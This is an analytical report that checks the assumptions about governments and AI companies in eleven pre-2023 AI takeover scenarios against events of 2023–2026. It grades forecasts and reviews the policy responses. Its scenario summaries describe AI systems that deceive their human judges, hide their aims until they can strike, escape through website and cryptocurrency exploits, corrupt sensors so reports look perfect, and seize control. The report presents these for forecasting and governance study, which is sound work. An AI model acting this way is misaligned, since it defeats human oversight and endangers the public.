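# What AI takeover scenarios written before 2023 assumed about governments and AI companies, checked against 2023–2026

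## Which scenarios and forecasts are being checked?

An AI takeover scenario is a narrative or argument in which AI systems end up in control against human wishes. Most of them rest on a technical worry that researchers call misalignment, in which developers train a system for one goal, it ends up with another, and by the time anyone notices, it is too capable to correct or switch off. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than its designers would also be better at designing machines than they are. Each machine could then build a cleverer successor, a process Good called the "intelligence explosion". From the 2000s, a small circle of philosophers, programmers and AI researchers, many of them writing on the forum LessWrong and related blogs, developed this into detailed stories of how people might lose control.

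An AI takeover scenario needs people who build the dangerous machine, and it needs everyone who might have stopped them to fail or act too late. These scenarios therefore assume something about governments, rival companies and foreign powers, even when they never mention them. Until the end of 2022 those assumptions were guesses, because few governments had yet had to take a position on the subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the assumptions can now be checked against what has happened since.

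This report checks eleven works, counting one series as a single work. The earliest dates from 2011, and the last appeared two weeks after ChatGPT. A few are forecasts, one is comic fiction, and at least one rests on premises that its author did not believe. These differences affect how the works can be scored. In the earliest works, a handful of programmers builds the dangerous system. By 2022, the builder is usually what people now call a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models.

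### The early pictures, 2011–2017

In June 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether the first group to build a self-improving AI would end up dominating everyone else. In the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky describes "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team has a few deep insights about intelligence and builds an AI in its basement that can rewrite its own code. The AI improves itself, absorbs the internet and works out how proteins fold. It then emails a DNA sequence to one of the laboratories that mail back finished proteins within 72 hours, which gives it a route to advanced nanotechnology.

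The only people with a role in this scenario are the programmers and the laboratory staff who fill the order. Hanson objected on economic grounds that innovation comes from large numbers of people sharing small improvements, so one isolated box would stay far behind the rest of the world. He still thought the scenario had a small chance of happening and deserved somebody's attention. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, governments came up as possible builders of AI, and Yudkowsky rated their record at building it very low.

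Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed this picture into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his takeover scenario, a project builds a "seed" AI that becomes better than its makers at improving itself, hides its aims while it prepares, and strikes once nobody can resist. Another passage imagines the preceding years, when driverless vehicles and military drones cause deadly accidents, the public argues about regulation, and engineers conclude from experience that smarter systems are safer. This stops being true once a system is smart enough to fake good behaviour. States play a much larger role in Bostrom's account than in Yudkowsky's. The successful project might be a government's own or an international one. Bostrom also expects that a government would probably try to nationalise a private project on its territory if it thought the project was close to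 success, and that powerful states might steal or sabotage projects abroad.

The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company. Its AI, Prometheus, first earns money by doing small online tasks, then makes films, then sells a vast range of inventions through front companies. The Omegas buy news channels, win trust with honest reporting and use that trust to steer elections until national governments have little power left and one organisation runs the planet. Voters and politicians appear throughout the story, mostly as people the Omegas manage. Strictly, this is a takeover by humans who have an AI, but later in the book Tegmark reworks the plot so that Prometheus escapes the Omegas' control.

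### Slow failures, 2019–2021

By 2019 machine learning had become an industry, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, wanted to get away from the story of a single AI that takes its makers by surprise. His *What failure looks like* (2019) instead offers two stories that both involve the whole of society.

In the first scenario, people hand more and more decisions to systems that are good at hitting measurable targets. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and legislators pass laws that only look like solutions. Some states slow this down, and they fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

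Christiano's other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tends to reward them because behaving well is a good way to gain influence, and they stay useful and appear harmless as long as doing so helps them gain it. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster sets off a chain of automation failures from which people cannot recover. Or, without any dramatic event, a military leader gives an order and finds that the automated institution does not carry it out.

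Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, went further in the same direction on 31 March 2021. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a set of stories with no single culprit. "Multipolar" means that several AI-equipped powers exist at once. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues no matter who performs each step. In Critch's example, a group walking to a restaurant still arrives if one walker is distracted.

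The main story is the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, those that hold back lose business, and the automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. The firms keep producing until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch tells several versions of this story with the roles changed. In one, regulators demand detailed reports, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated firms, and the strict countries loosen theirs or lose importance. By the time citizens want a shutdown, governments could achieve it only through civil war. Flash War, a much shorter story, involves no companies. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, both promise total retaliation, and a malfunction on one side starts the war.

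A week later Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months before and which resembles Critch's story. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training target that captures what people want. Governments are more active in this story than in any of the other texts. AI runs factories, finance and weapons procurement, and American defence officials care most about keeping the boom as fast at home as it is in China. When criminals' drones become a menace, new rules make attacks traceable, and the rules work. Treaties seem to work as well. People patch every failure they find by adding cameras, auditors and penalties, all of which AI systems build and run.

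Society ends up with a huge apparatus for making sure no trouble ever gets reported. Everyone can see this is frightening, but neither the United States nor China can stop alone without giving up its military standing. In the end the machines corrupt the sensors and the reports stay perfect. Christiano said that society copes better in this story than he really expected, but that the outcome is worse.

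Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", posted in August 2021, is the closest in the set to a plain forecast. Kokotajlo, then a researcher on long-term AI risk, tried to describe the most likely course of events year by year from 2022. In his account, chatbots spread, companies spend ever more on training, and political movements use AI for propaganda and censorship until the internet splits into ideological territories, one of them under the Chinese Communist Party. States also compete over advanced chips, partly through export controls. The account stops in 2026 with no takeover yet in sight.

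### Stories set in the near future, 2022

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is the funniest and most technically detailed of these texts. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment to satisfy a journal reviewer, then goes out to bars. Overnight, the model in the experiment realizes that it is an agent in a world. It has read old internet stories about Clippy, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and concludes that it might be Clippy. It copies itself out through a badly coded website, exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency's code to take money, and spends $50 million an hour on computing power.

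In this scenario, states have already responded to an earlier disaster by agreeing on an international AI accord, the Taipei Entente. It requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days (a measure of total computation), give a month's notice and get an ethics board's approval. The researcher's experiment falls below that threshold, so it doesn't have to be reported.

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most closely argued of the scenarios in July 2022. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* concerns an imaginary company, Magma, and a single model, Alex. "Transformative AI" means AI powerful enough to remake the world through an explosion of research and development. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks and rewards it when human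 judges approve of the result. The plot then goes like this:

1. Alex becomes a capable planner and learns a great deal about its own training, including the habits and blind spots of the people who judge it.
2. Since judges make mistakes, the best way to collect reward is to look safe at all times and to deceive them where deception pays.
3. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on science. They change the world so quickly that people lose track of what they are doing.
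4. Seizing control now serves almost any goal Alex might have better than obedience does, and the copies act on that.

The story is about Magma's staff, and Cotra deliberately left governments almost entirely out of it. It assumes that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions. Cotra adopted these assumptions to show where they lead, and called the exact scenario very unlikely.

Her colleague Holden Karnofsky then brought the outside world back into the analysis with his nearcasts of August and September 2022. A nearcast is an attempt to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives very soon, or in a world otherwise much like today's. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) supposes that Magma could build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before a competitor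 could deploy it. Magma risks a takeover by its own system if it goes ahead, and a less careful developer may build one anyway if it holds back.

The two pieces are mostly about what a well-meaning company should do with that head start, so they read more like plans than stories. Magma might use safe systems to find security holes before hostile systems do, to speed up alignment research, or to help governments detect dangerous projects and enforce rules against them. The September piece adds an international agency, the IAIA, which tracks AI projects. It also allows for governments suppressing dangerous projects by force.

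*The next decades might be wild* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022), the last text, is modelled on Kokotajlo's forecast but covers several decades, the longest period of any text here. In one incident, somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, then dies out because it kills its hosts faster than it spreads. In others, a model tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre, and a medical model hacks a computing cluster and writes to strangers, asking them to take part in an unexplained experiment. Each incident gets a few days of news, and then the public moves on. In April 2023 Hobbhahn added a note saying that the dates now looked too late and that many of the events placed in the 2030s would probably happen before 2030.

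### What governments do in them

The texts differ on the role of governments, so the table sorts them by whether governments play no significant part, try to act and fail, or make decisions that help determine the outcome. Critch appears twice because the Production Web and Flash War differ on this point. Two placements are debatable. In Christiano's 2021 story, regulators succeed for years before the machinery fails, and in Hobbhahn's the public fails as much as any government does.

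| Role of governments | Text | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yudkowsky, basement picture | Nothing in the plot |
| Absent | Cotra, Magma | Almost nothing, by design |
| Present but ineffective | Tegmark, Omega Team | Lose power through elections they think are free |
| Present but ineffective | Christiano, 2019 | Regulate, fall to lobbying, or brake and drop behind |
| Present but ineffective | Critch, Production Web | Demand reports and cannot keep up |
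| Present but ineffective | Gwern, Clippy | Agree a reporting threshold that the run slips under |
| Present but ineffective | Hobbhahn | Feel little lasting pressure after each incident |
| Active | Bostrom | Run projects, or seize and sabotage them |
| Active | Christiano, 2021 | Regulate, sign treaties and compete militarily |
| Active | Critch, Flash War | Start the war |
| Active | Kokotajlo | Censor, spread propaganda and fight over chips |
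| Active | Karnofsky | Act as partners and enforcers |

### Dates, 2022–2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
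- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 1 August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 3 November 2026: the United States holds midterm elections.

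## How can a story about the future be scored?

A list of predictions is easy to score. Each edition of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the report marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. A story is harder to score because its writer mixes things they expect with things they made up to keep the plot moving, and seldom says which are which.

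A longer story is also less likely to be entirely correct. If a scenario contains 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them come true is 0.8 to the power of 35, or about 1 in 2,500. Even a forecaster with excellent judgement will almost certainly get something wrong in a story that long, so a single error proves very little about their judgement.

In real stories, the claims depend on one another. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, starting with 2022 and building each year on the one before. A mistake about an early year can make the later ones wrong too, and he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. In an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. He still thinks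 stories are worth writing, partly because they make an author notice questions that nobody has asked yet.

Some scenarios are meant for comparing strategies, not for predicting events. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk) recommends that AI governance researchers use such scenarios to complement forecasting when nobody can predict reliably. Karnofsky's nearcasts have a similar purpose.

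### Forecasts, assumptions and omissions

A forecast is a claim that the author expected to come true. In his account of 2026, Kokotajlo forecasts that various countries will have a patchwork of rules against AI-powered propaganda. The rules might cover Facebook but not the *New York Times*, or advertisers but not political campaigns, and governments often enforce them poorly. This forecast describes the world at a given date, so it can be right or wrong.

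A simplifying assumption is a premise that an author adopts to make an argument clear, without claiming that it is likely. Cotra assumed that companies would race to train the most powerful models they could, without pausing before the dangerous point. She made this assumption not because she believed it but to set aside the question of how people would respond to warning signs, which in her experience kept diverting conversations about the chance of a takeover. It would therefore be unfair to mark her down if companies turn out to be more careful.

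The same essay does make a forecast on this subject, though, and readers can fairly hold Cotra to it. She expected that if enormously powerful AI is possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and that everyone else will feel some pressure to build it first.

An omission is an actor or event that the author leaves out, though the plot depends on the actor doing nothing or the event not happening. No government appears in Yudkowsky's basement story. The plot works only if governments stay idle or the AI moves too fast for their reaction to matter, though he didn't forecast that they would stay idle. Grading an omission means asking whether the missing actor has done anything and, if so, whether that would have changed the plot. For example, a law that covers companies with thousands of chips might stop Magma but not apply to an AI built in a basement.

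| Kind of claim | What to check | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Whether it happened, and when | The author made an error |
| Simplifying assumption | Whether the world resembles it | The argument applies to fewer real situations, and the author made no error |
| Omission | Whether the missing actor acted in a way that would change the plot | The plot is weaker, and the author made an error only if they offered the story as a forecast |

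Each claim gets one of four grades. A claim "held" if events matched it in substance, and it "failed" if events clearly went the other way. It "partly held" if the author predicted the right development but got its date, size or actor wrong. For example, Kokotajlo's battle over chips between the United States and China partly held, because he placed it in 2024 and it began in 2022. A claim is "untested" if the situation it describes hasn't come up yet.

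### The grading of *What 2026 looks like*

Jonny Spicer graded the years 2022 to 2024 of Kokotajlo's scenario in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He spent about an hour pulling out everything he could reasonably read as a prediction and scoring each item 0, 1 or 2 for correctness, mostly by intuition, with an occasional quick search. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster, who didn't check every item and doesn't endorse every score.

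| Spicer's grade | Items for 2022 | Items for 2023 | Items for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All items | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The right-hand column differs from Spicer's own totals of 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, while his yearly counts add up to 35. He gives an average correctness score of 1.43 out of 2, but the yearly counts produce 1.34. Neither slip changes the result much. On the yearly counts, 54% of the items were fully correct, and that share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

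That is a strong record for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. Spicer was most impressed by the technical and commercial predictions, such as the estimate that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It seemed to him that claims about specific technical matters did better than claims about society.

The score is of little use for judging what Kokotajlo expected of governments. His text for 2022 and 2023 describes no government actions. The text for 2024 includes the chip battle, Russian propaganda, and Chinese leaders who grow more confident about annexing Taiwan. So perhaps half a dozen of the 35 items can be about governments, and none can be about regulating AI. The patchwork rules and the line about Western governments being "gears-locked" are in the text for 2026, which Spicer didn't grade.

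Kokotajlo reviewed his own scenario with Collier in 2026. He agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, though he thought his claims were too vague to show by how much. He had underestimated the number of chatbot users, which he put at hundreds of millions.

The big miss was the prediction that AI propaganda would split the internet into ideological territories. "I think I basically missed this," he said. His best explanation is that he extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left. That then became unfashionable, and some of the companies sided with Donald Trump. Even so, he isn't certain that he was wrong. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, which makes the forecast hard for him to grade even in the year it was about.

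Kokotajlo and his colleagues included more numbers in his next scenario, *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Comparing pace is a better way to score a story than counting correct predictions, because it separates a wrong direction from a wrong speed. But it requires a measurable quantity, and it is hard to see what that would be for predictions about a parliament.

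### Governance forecasts with a deadline

The State of AI Report offers a useful comparison, because its authors commit to their wording in advance. Its five editions from 2018 to 2022 made 39 predictions, and the authors counted 21 of them as hits. Very few concerned how governments would treat AI or how AI organisations would run themselves. The clearest five, from the full list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), are these:

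| Edition | Prediction for the following year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, blocks an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine-learning firm | Miss |
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss |
| 2018 | A major research institution stops publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns | Hit |
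| 2019 | A major AI company makes a substantial change to its governance model | Miss |
| 2022 | An elected politician in Britain, the United States or the EU backs regulating labs that work on artificial general intelligence like biosafety labs | Miss |

The one prediction counted as correct was scored generously. The evidence cited for it is OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2, but the company's stated worry at the time was misuse, not geopolitics.

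In all four misses, the forecasters expected somebody in authority to act within a year, and nobody did. The usual error in takeover stories is the opposite, that nobody in authority acts at all. The chip prediction shows how both errors can happen. It was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The State of AI Report attributes most of its misses to timing more than direction.

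Benaich and Hogarth (2022) made the biosafety prediction in *State of AI Report 2022*, published on 11 October, seven weeks before ChatGPT. When they graded the prediction a year later, calls for regulation had grown, but they found no politician who backed the biosafety model.

Five predictions are too few to support a hit rate, but the authors' own review of everything they had predicted up to 2024 shows a similar pattern. Counting each partial hit as half, they scored 75% on what the industry would do, 38% on geopolitics and 67% on policy, though the policy score covers only six predictions.

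### How far should one year move a belief?

A grade only covers what has already happened. To learn about the future from it, a reader has to ask how likely the same events would have been if a different view of governments were true. Using Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the initial probability of each view by the probability of the evidence under that view, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

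One view, "ignore", is that governments ignore AI until there is a disaster. Another, "respond", is that they react once they can see what the systems can do. Someone who had read mostly takeover stories by 2022 might have given "ignore" a probability of 0.7 and "respond" 0.3. In 2023 there was an open letter, a summit and an executive order. If a year like that has a probability of 0.1 under "ignore" and 0.6 under "respond", the probability of "ignore" falls to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28, and the probability of "respond" rises to 0.72.

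This result depends mostly on the figure of 0.1. A sceptic could reply that summits and speeches are easy for politicians, and that a year like 2023 had a 0.3 chance even if governments were going to ignore the real problem. The probability of "ignore" then falls only to 0.54. The disagreement is then about what counts as ignoring AI, so it matters to separate attention, laws, and changes in what companies do.

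The result also depends on which views are included. A third view might be that attention comes in cycles, rising after a striking event and then fading. This example gives that view a probability of 0.2 and shrinks the other two in proportion. A year like 2023 is as likely under "cycles" as under "respond", because a peak looks the same whether or not a trough follows it. The example then adds a hypothetical quiet year.

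| View | Before 2023 | Chance of a year like 2023 | After 2023 | Chance of a quiet year next | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Respond | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Cycles | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.49 |

After 2023, the probability of "respond" reaches 0.45 with three views, compared with 0.72 with only two, because "cycles" explains the year equally well. One quiet year then makes "cycles" the most likely view and brings "ignore" most of the way back to one in three. Anyone who stopped checking at the end of 2023 would have been far too confident that governments would keep responding.

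### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who grades an old story knows how things turned out. In 2025, before grading anything, Spicer had to use his judgement to decide what counted as a prediction about 2022, and he treated the line "The hype is building" as one. When he had OpenAI's o3-mini model extract predictions from the same text, it made plenty of mistakes but also found two valid predictions that he had missed.

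Kokotajlo anticipated such criticism in 2021, when he wrote that anyone who held the story's errors against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from that year. This is a fair test of one forecaster against another, but a reader who wrote nothing in 2021 can still check whether governments behaved as he described.

Hindsight is harder on omissions. A story without governments looks strange after the Bletchley summit, and it looked much less strange in 2011.

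The choice of texts also introduces bias. Kokotajlo wrote his scenario for a workshop on short stories about the future, and people are more likely to go back and grade a story that turned out to be accurate, so his 54% probably overstates how accurate such stories usually are. The eleven texts are takeover scenarios and related forecasts by people who worried about AI, so they can't show what most people expected of governments before 2023.

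No AI system has attempted a takeover of the kind these scenarios describe, so the record covers only their early stages. Cotra thought this might stay true until very late. Researchers can't safely give a model a real chance to overpower humanity, and she expected both sides of the debate to keep citing the same ambiguous evidence for years.

The best-graded scenario has the same gap. In a later note, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 ended in an AI takeover. He had stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write.

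## Did governments ignore AI until it was too late?

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, wrote that stories about AI risk often assume society will either fail to see the danger until it is too late or do little about it. He called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Authors seldom stated it, but their plots relied on it, since a government that saw an AI about to seize power would presumably try to stop it.

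Barnett thought the events of 2023 had already disproved the assumption, and he expected rules to keep tightening as AI improved. But the assumption combines two claims: that governments won't notice the risk, and that they won't do anything effective about it. The events of 2023 are strong evidence about whether governments notice, but much weaker evidence about whether their response is enough.

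### Where the assumption appears

The basement story is Barnett's clearest case. A small team works in obscurity, and its AI overtakes everyone in, as Yudkowsky put it in 2011, "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Even diligent officials could miss it, because the story assumes that AI will have no large visible effects until just before the takeover.

Barnett also drew on Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky asked how people would know when it was time to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when they began to cough.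 Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky argues that people in a group often fail to react to signs of a fire because nobody wants to look panicky. Each person stays calm and watches the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm gets people to leave, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm makes the possible fire common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody loses face by leaving.

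Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never provide such a moment. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky expected that people would be able to dispute the significance of every impressive AI result, and that heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against alarmism when the final advance was made. If the public did panic, he thought a Hollywood film would probably be the cause, and people would worry about trivial dangers.

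Yudkowsky was mainly addressing researchers who kept putting off safety work, and he wrote little about governments. The passage most relevant to governments is his "law of continued failure", which Barnett didn't quote. Yudkowsky argued that institutions that fall far short today will also fall short after the next shock. His example was that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number won't become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

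Barnett's third text was Hobbhahn's scenario, in which people forget AI incidents as quickly as they forget oil spills. The philosopher Stefan Schubert had objected to this in a comment on the original post. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them fear a wave of others, but that harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them far more.

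Barnett's quotation makes the society in Hobbhahn's scenario seem less attentive to AI than it is. In the full scenario, officials in the 2020s try to get control of AI but spend all their time on scams, hacks and liability disputes. AI safety gains political allies and then gets caught up in the culture wars, so a bill to audit models for basic failures also gets clauses on inequality and autonomous weapons. In the 2030s the public demands regulation, as it did for banks after 2008, and governments pass laws that "basically achieve nothing" except to make those governments more popular. Because Hobbhahn forecast that governments would notice the problem and handle it badly, speeches and summits alone can't refute the forecast.

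### Who believed it before 2023

People around MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, held a strong form of this assumption. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that governments would not act sensibly even after a visible AI accident. In early 2021 he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as a rehearsal for AI. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, has few defenders and little money behind it. He reasoned that if governments wouldn't ban it after Covid, they wouldn't restrain an industry with enormous profits at stake. By October 2022 he saw no ban in prospect. He wrote that anyone who still expected governments to act sensibly had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

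Soares's readers on LessWrong differed in how far they shared this view. Kokotajlo wrote that the only viable counterargument he had heard was that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, which left perhaps a 10% hope of sane AI policy. Two other safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, had expected a warning shot to influence AI companies more than governments. Lawrence Chan was more hopeful. He expected the US government to take AI more seriously than Covid because it saw AI as a national security issue and the subject was less partisan.

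A British reader commented on the copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good by careful calculation, that the pandemic had left them thinking policy was easy to influence. Britain later became the first country to set up an AI safety institute. Another commenter pointed to a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. By the end of May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The market was small and its question vaguely worded, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how remote the idea seemed.

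Gooen (2021), in *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*, compared governments' lack of reaction with what would happen if a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal. He added that the neglect might be temporary, because government neglect can end quickly, particularly in the United States.

A year later, the researcher Katja Grace made the fullest case against the assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She made fun of colleagues who were willing to try building a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it delusional to ask the world not to build a bad one. She quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who had predicted that any attempt to slow AI by regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology and the jobs it brings.

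Grace replied with a list of valuable technologies that countries have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also didn't find AI risk hard to explain. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing it with strangers, and a make-up artist in a cosmetics shop had given her a long rant about it.

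These are anecdotes, and Grace published them three weeks after ChatGPT came out, although she had been making the case in person for months. Critch replied that he had been saying the same since about 2017, after similar conversations with Uber drivers and academics. He said the basic argument is just that things smarter than us can outsmart us. He complained that LessWrong readers reacted badly to the idea of working with outsiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, disagreed and said people there suggested coordination all the time. Another commenter pointed out that the whole field of AI governance rests on the idea. So the assumption was common among technical researchers on a few websites, but plenty of people in the same circles rejected it.

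The best evidence that people sincerely expected governments to ignore AI is that they were surprised when policymakers paid attention. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that the public and policymakers had been "more receptive" to arguments about extinction than it expected, and that their responses had been fairly reasonable. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that at the beginning of 2023, MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

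### Eleven months

| Date in 2023 | Event | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter asking for a pause | 3.7 |
| 16 May | Senate hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI | 5.5 |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk | 6 |
| 13 September | First of the Senate's AI Insight Forums | 9.5 |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 11 |
| 1 November | United States announces an AI Safety Institute | 11 |
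| 2 November | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute | 11 |

The Future of Life Institute published its letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first version of ChatGPT. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No lab stopped. A week after the letter, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. According to MIRI, his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

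At the Senate hearing in May, Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal took this warning about takeover to be about unemployment, suggesting that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

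That reading was harder to defend two weeks later, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of researchers and public figures, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that said reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which said it was also drafting an executive order.

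Schumer held nine closed-door Insight Forums between September and December. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first, and Bourgon attended one in December on "doomsday scenarios".

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, co-author of the State of AI Report, as chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched at the Bletchley summit. A week earlier, Sunak had said in a speech that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

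Hogarth and his co-author, Nathan Benaich, had found little political interest when they published their 2022 report. Thirteen months later, Hogarth was running a government body that tested AI models.

### What set it off

The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes two kinds of event that might alert people. A typical warning shot would be an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, while a typical fire alarm would be an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people had widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow.

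Neither description fits 2023. No AI had tried to escape, and nobody had died in an AI disaster. Barnett observed that AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. The most famous incident of early 2023 came in February, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. People were reacting to a display of ability, but they didn't agree on what it meant.

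Public access to the system mattered. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, AI researchers were impressed, but no Senate leader asked anyone to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. A commenter on Grace's essay recalled that President Obama, near the end of his term, had asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that the conclusion was that the book described no immediate threat and needed no attention. By the summer of 2023, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, were warning the public themselves, so politicians who took the subject seriously had leading scientists on their side.

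Barnett gave most of the credit to the language models and little to campaigners. The timing supports him, since the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI safety in January 2015 also had famous signatories, but no summit or executive order followed. But people whose job was to reduce extinction risk organised both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and they had their arguments ready when ChatGPT's release brought them an audience. Without them, politicians might have spent 2023 discussing AI's effects on jobs, copyright and school essays instead.

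No accident or disaster prompted Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but several scenarios expected harm to come before regulation. In Gwern's story, states agree to limit training runs after a disaster. In Bostrom's account of the years before a takeover, accidents start the argument about regulation. Schubert had predicted that people would react strongly to AI harm, but he had not claimed that governments would act without it.

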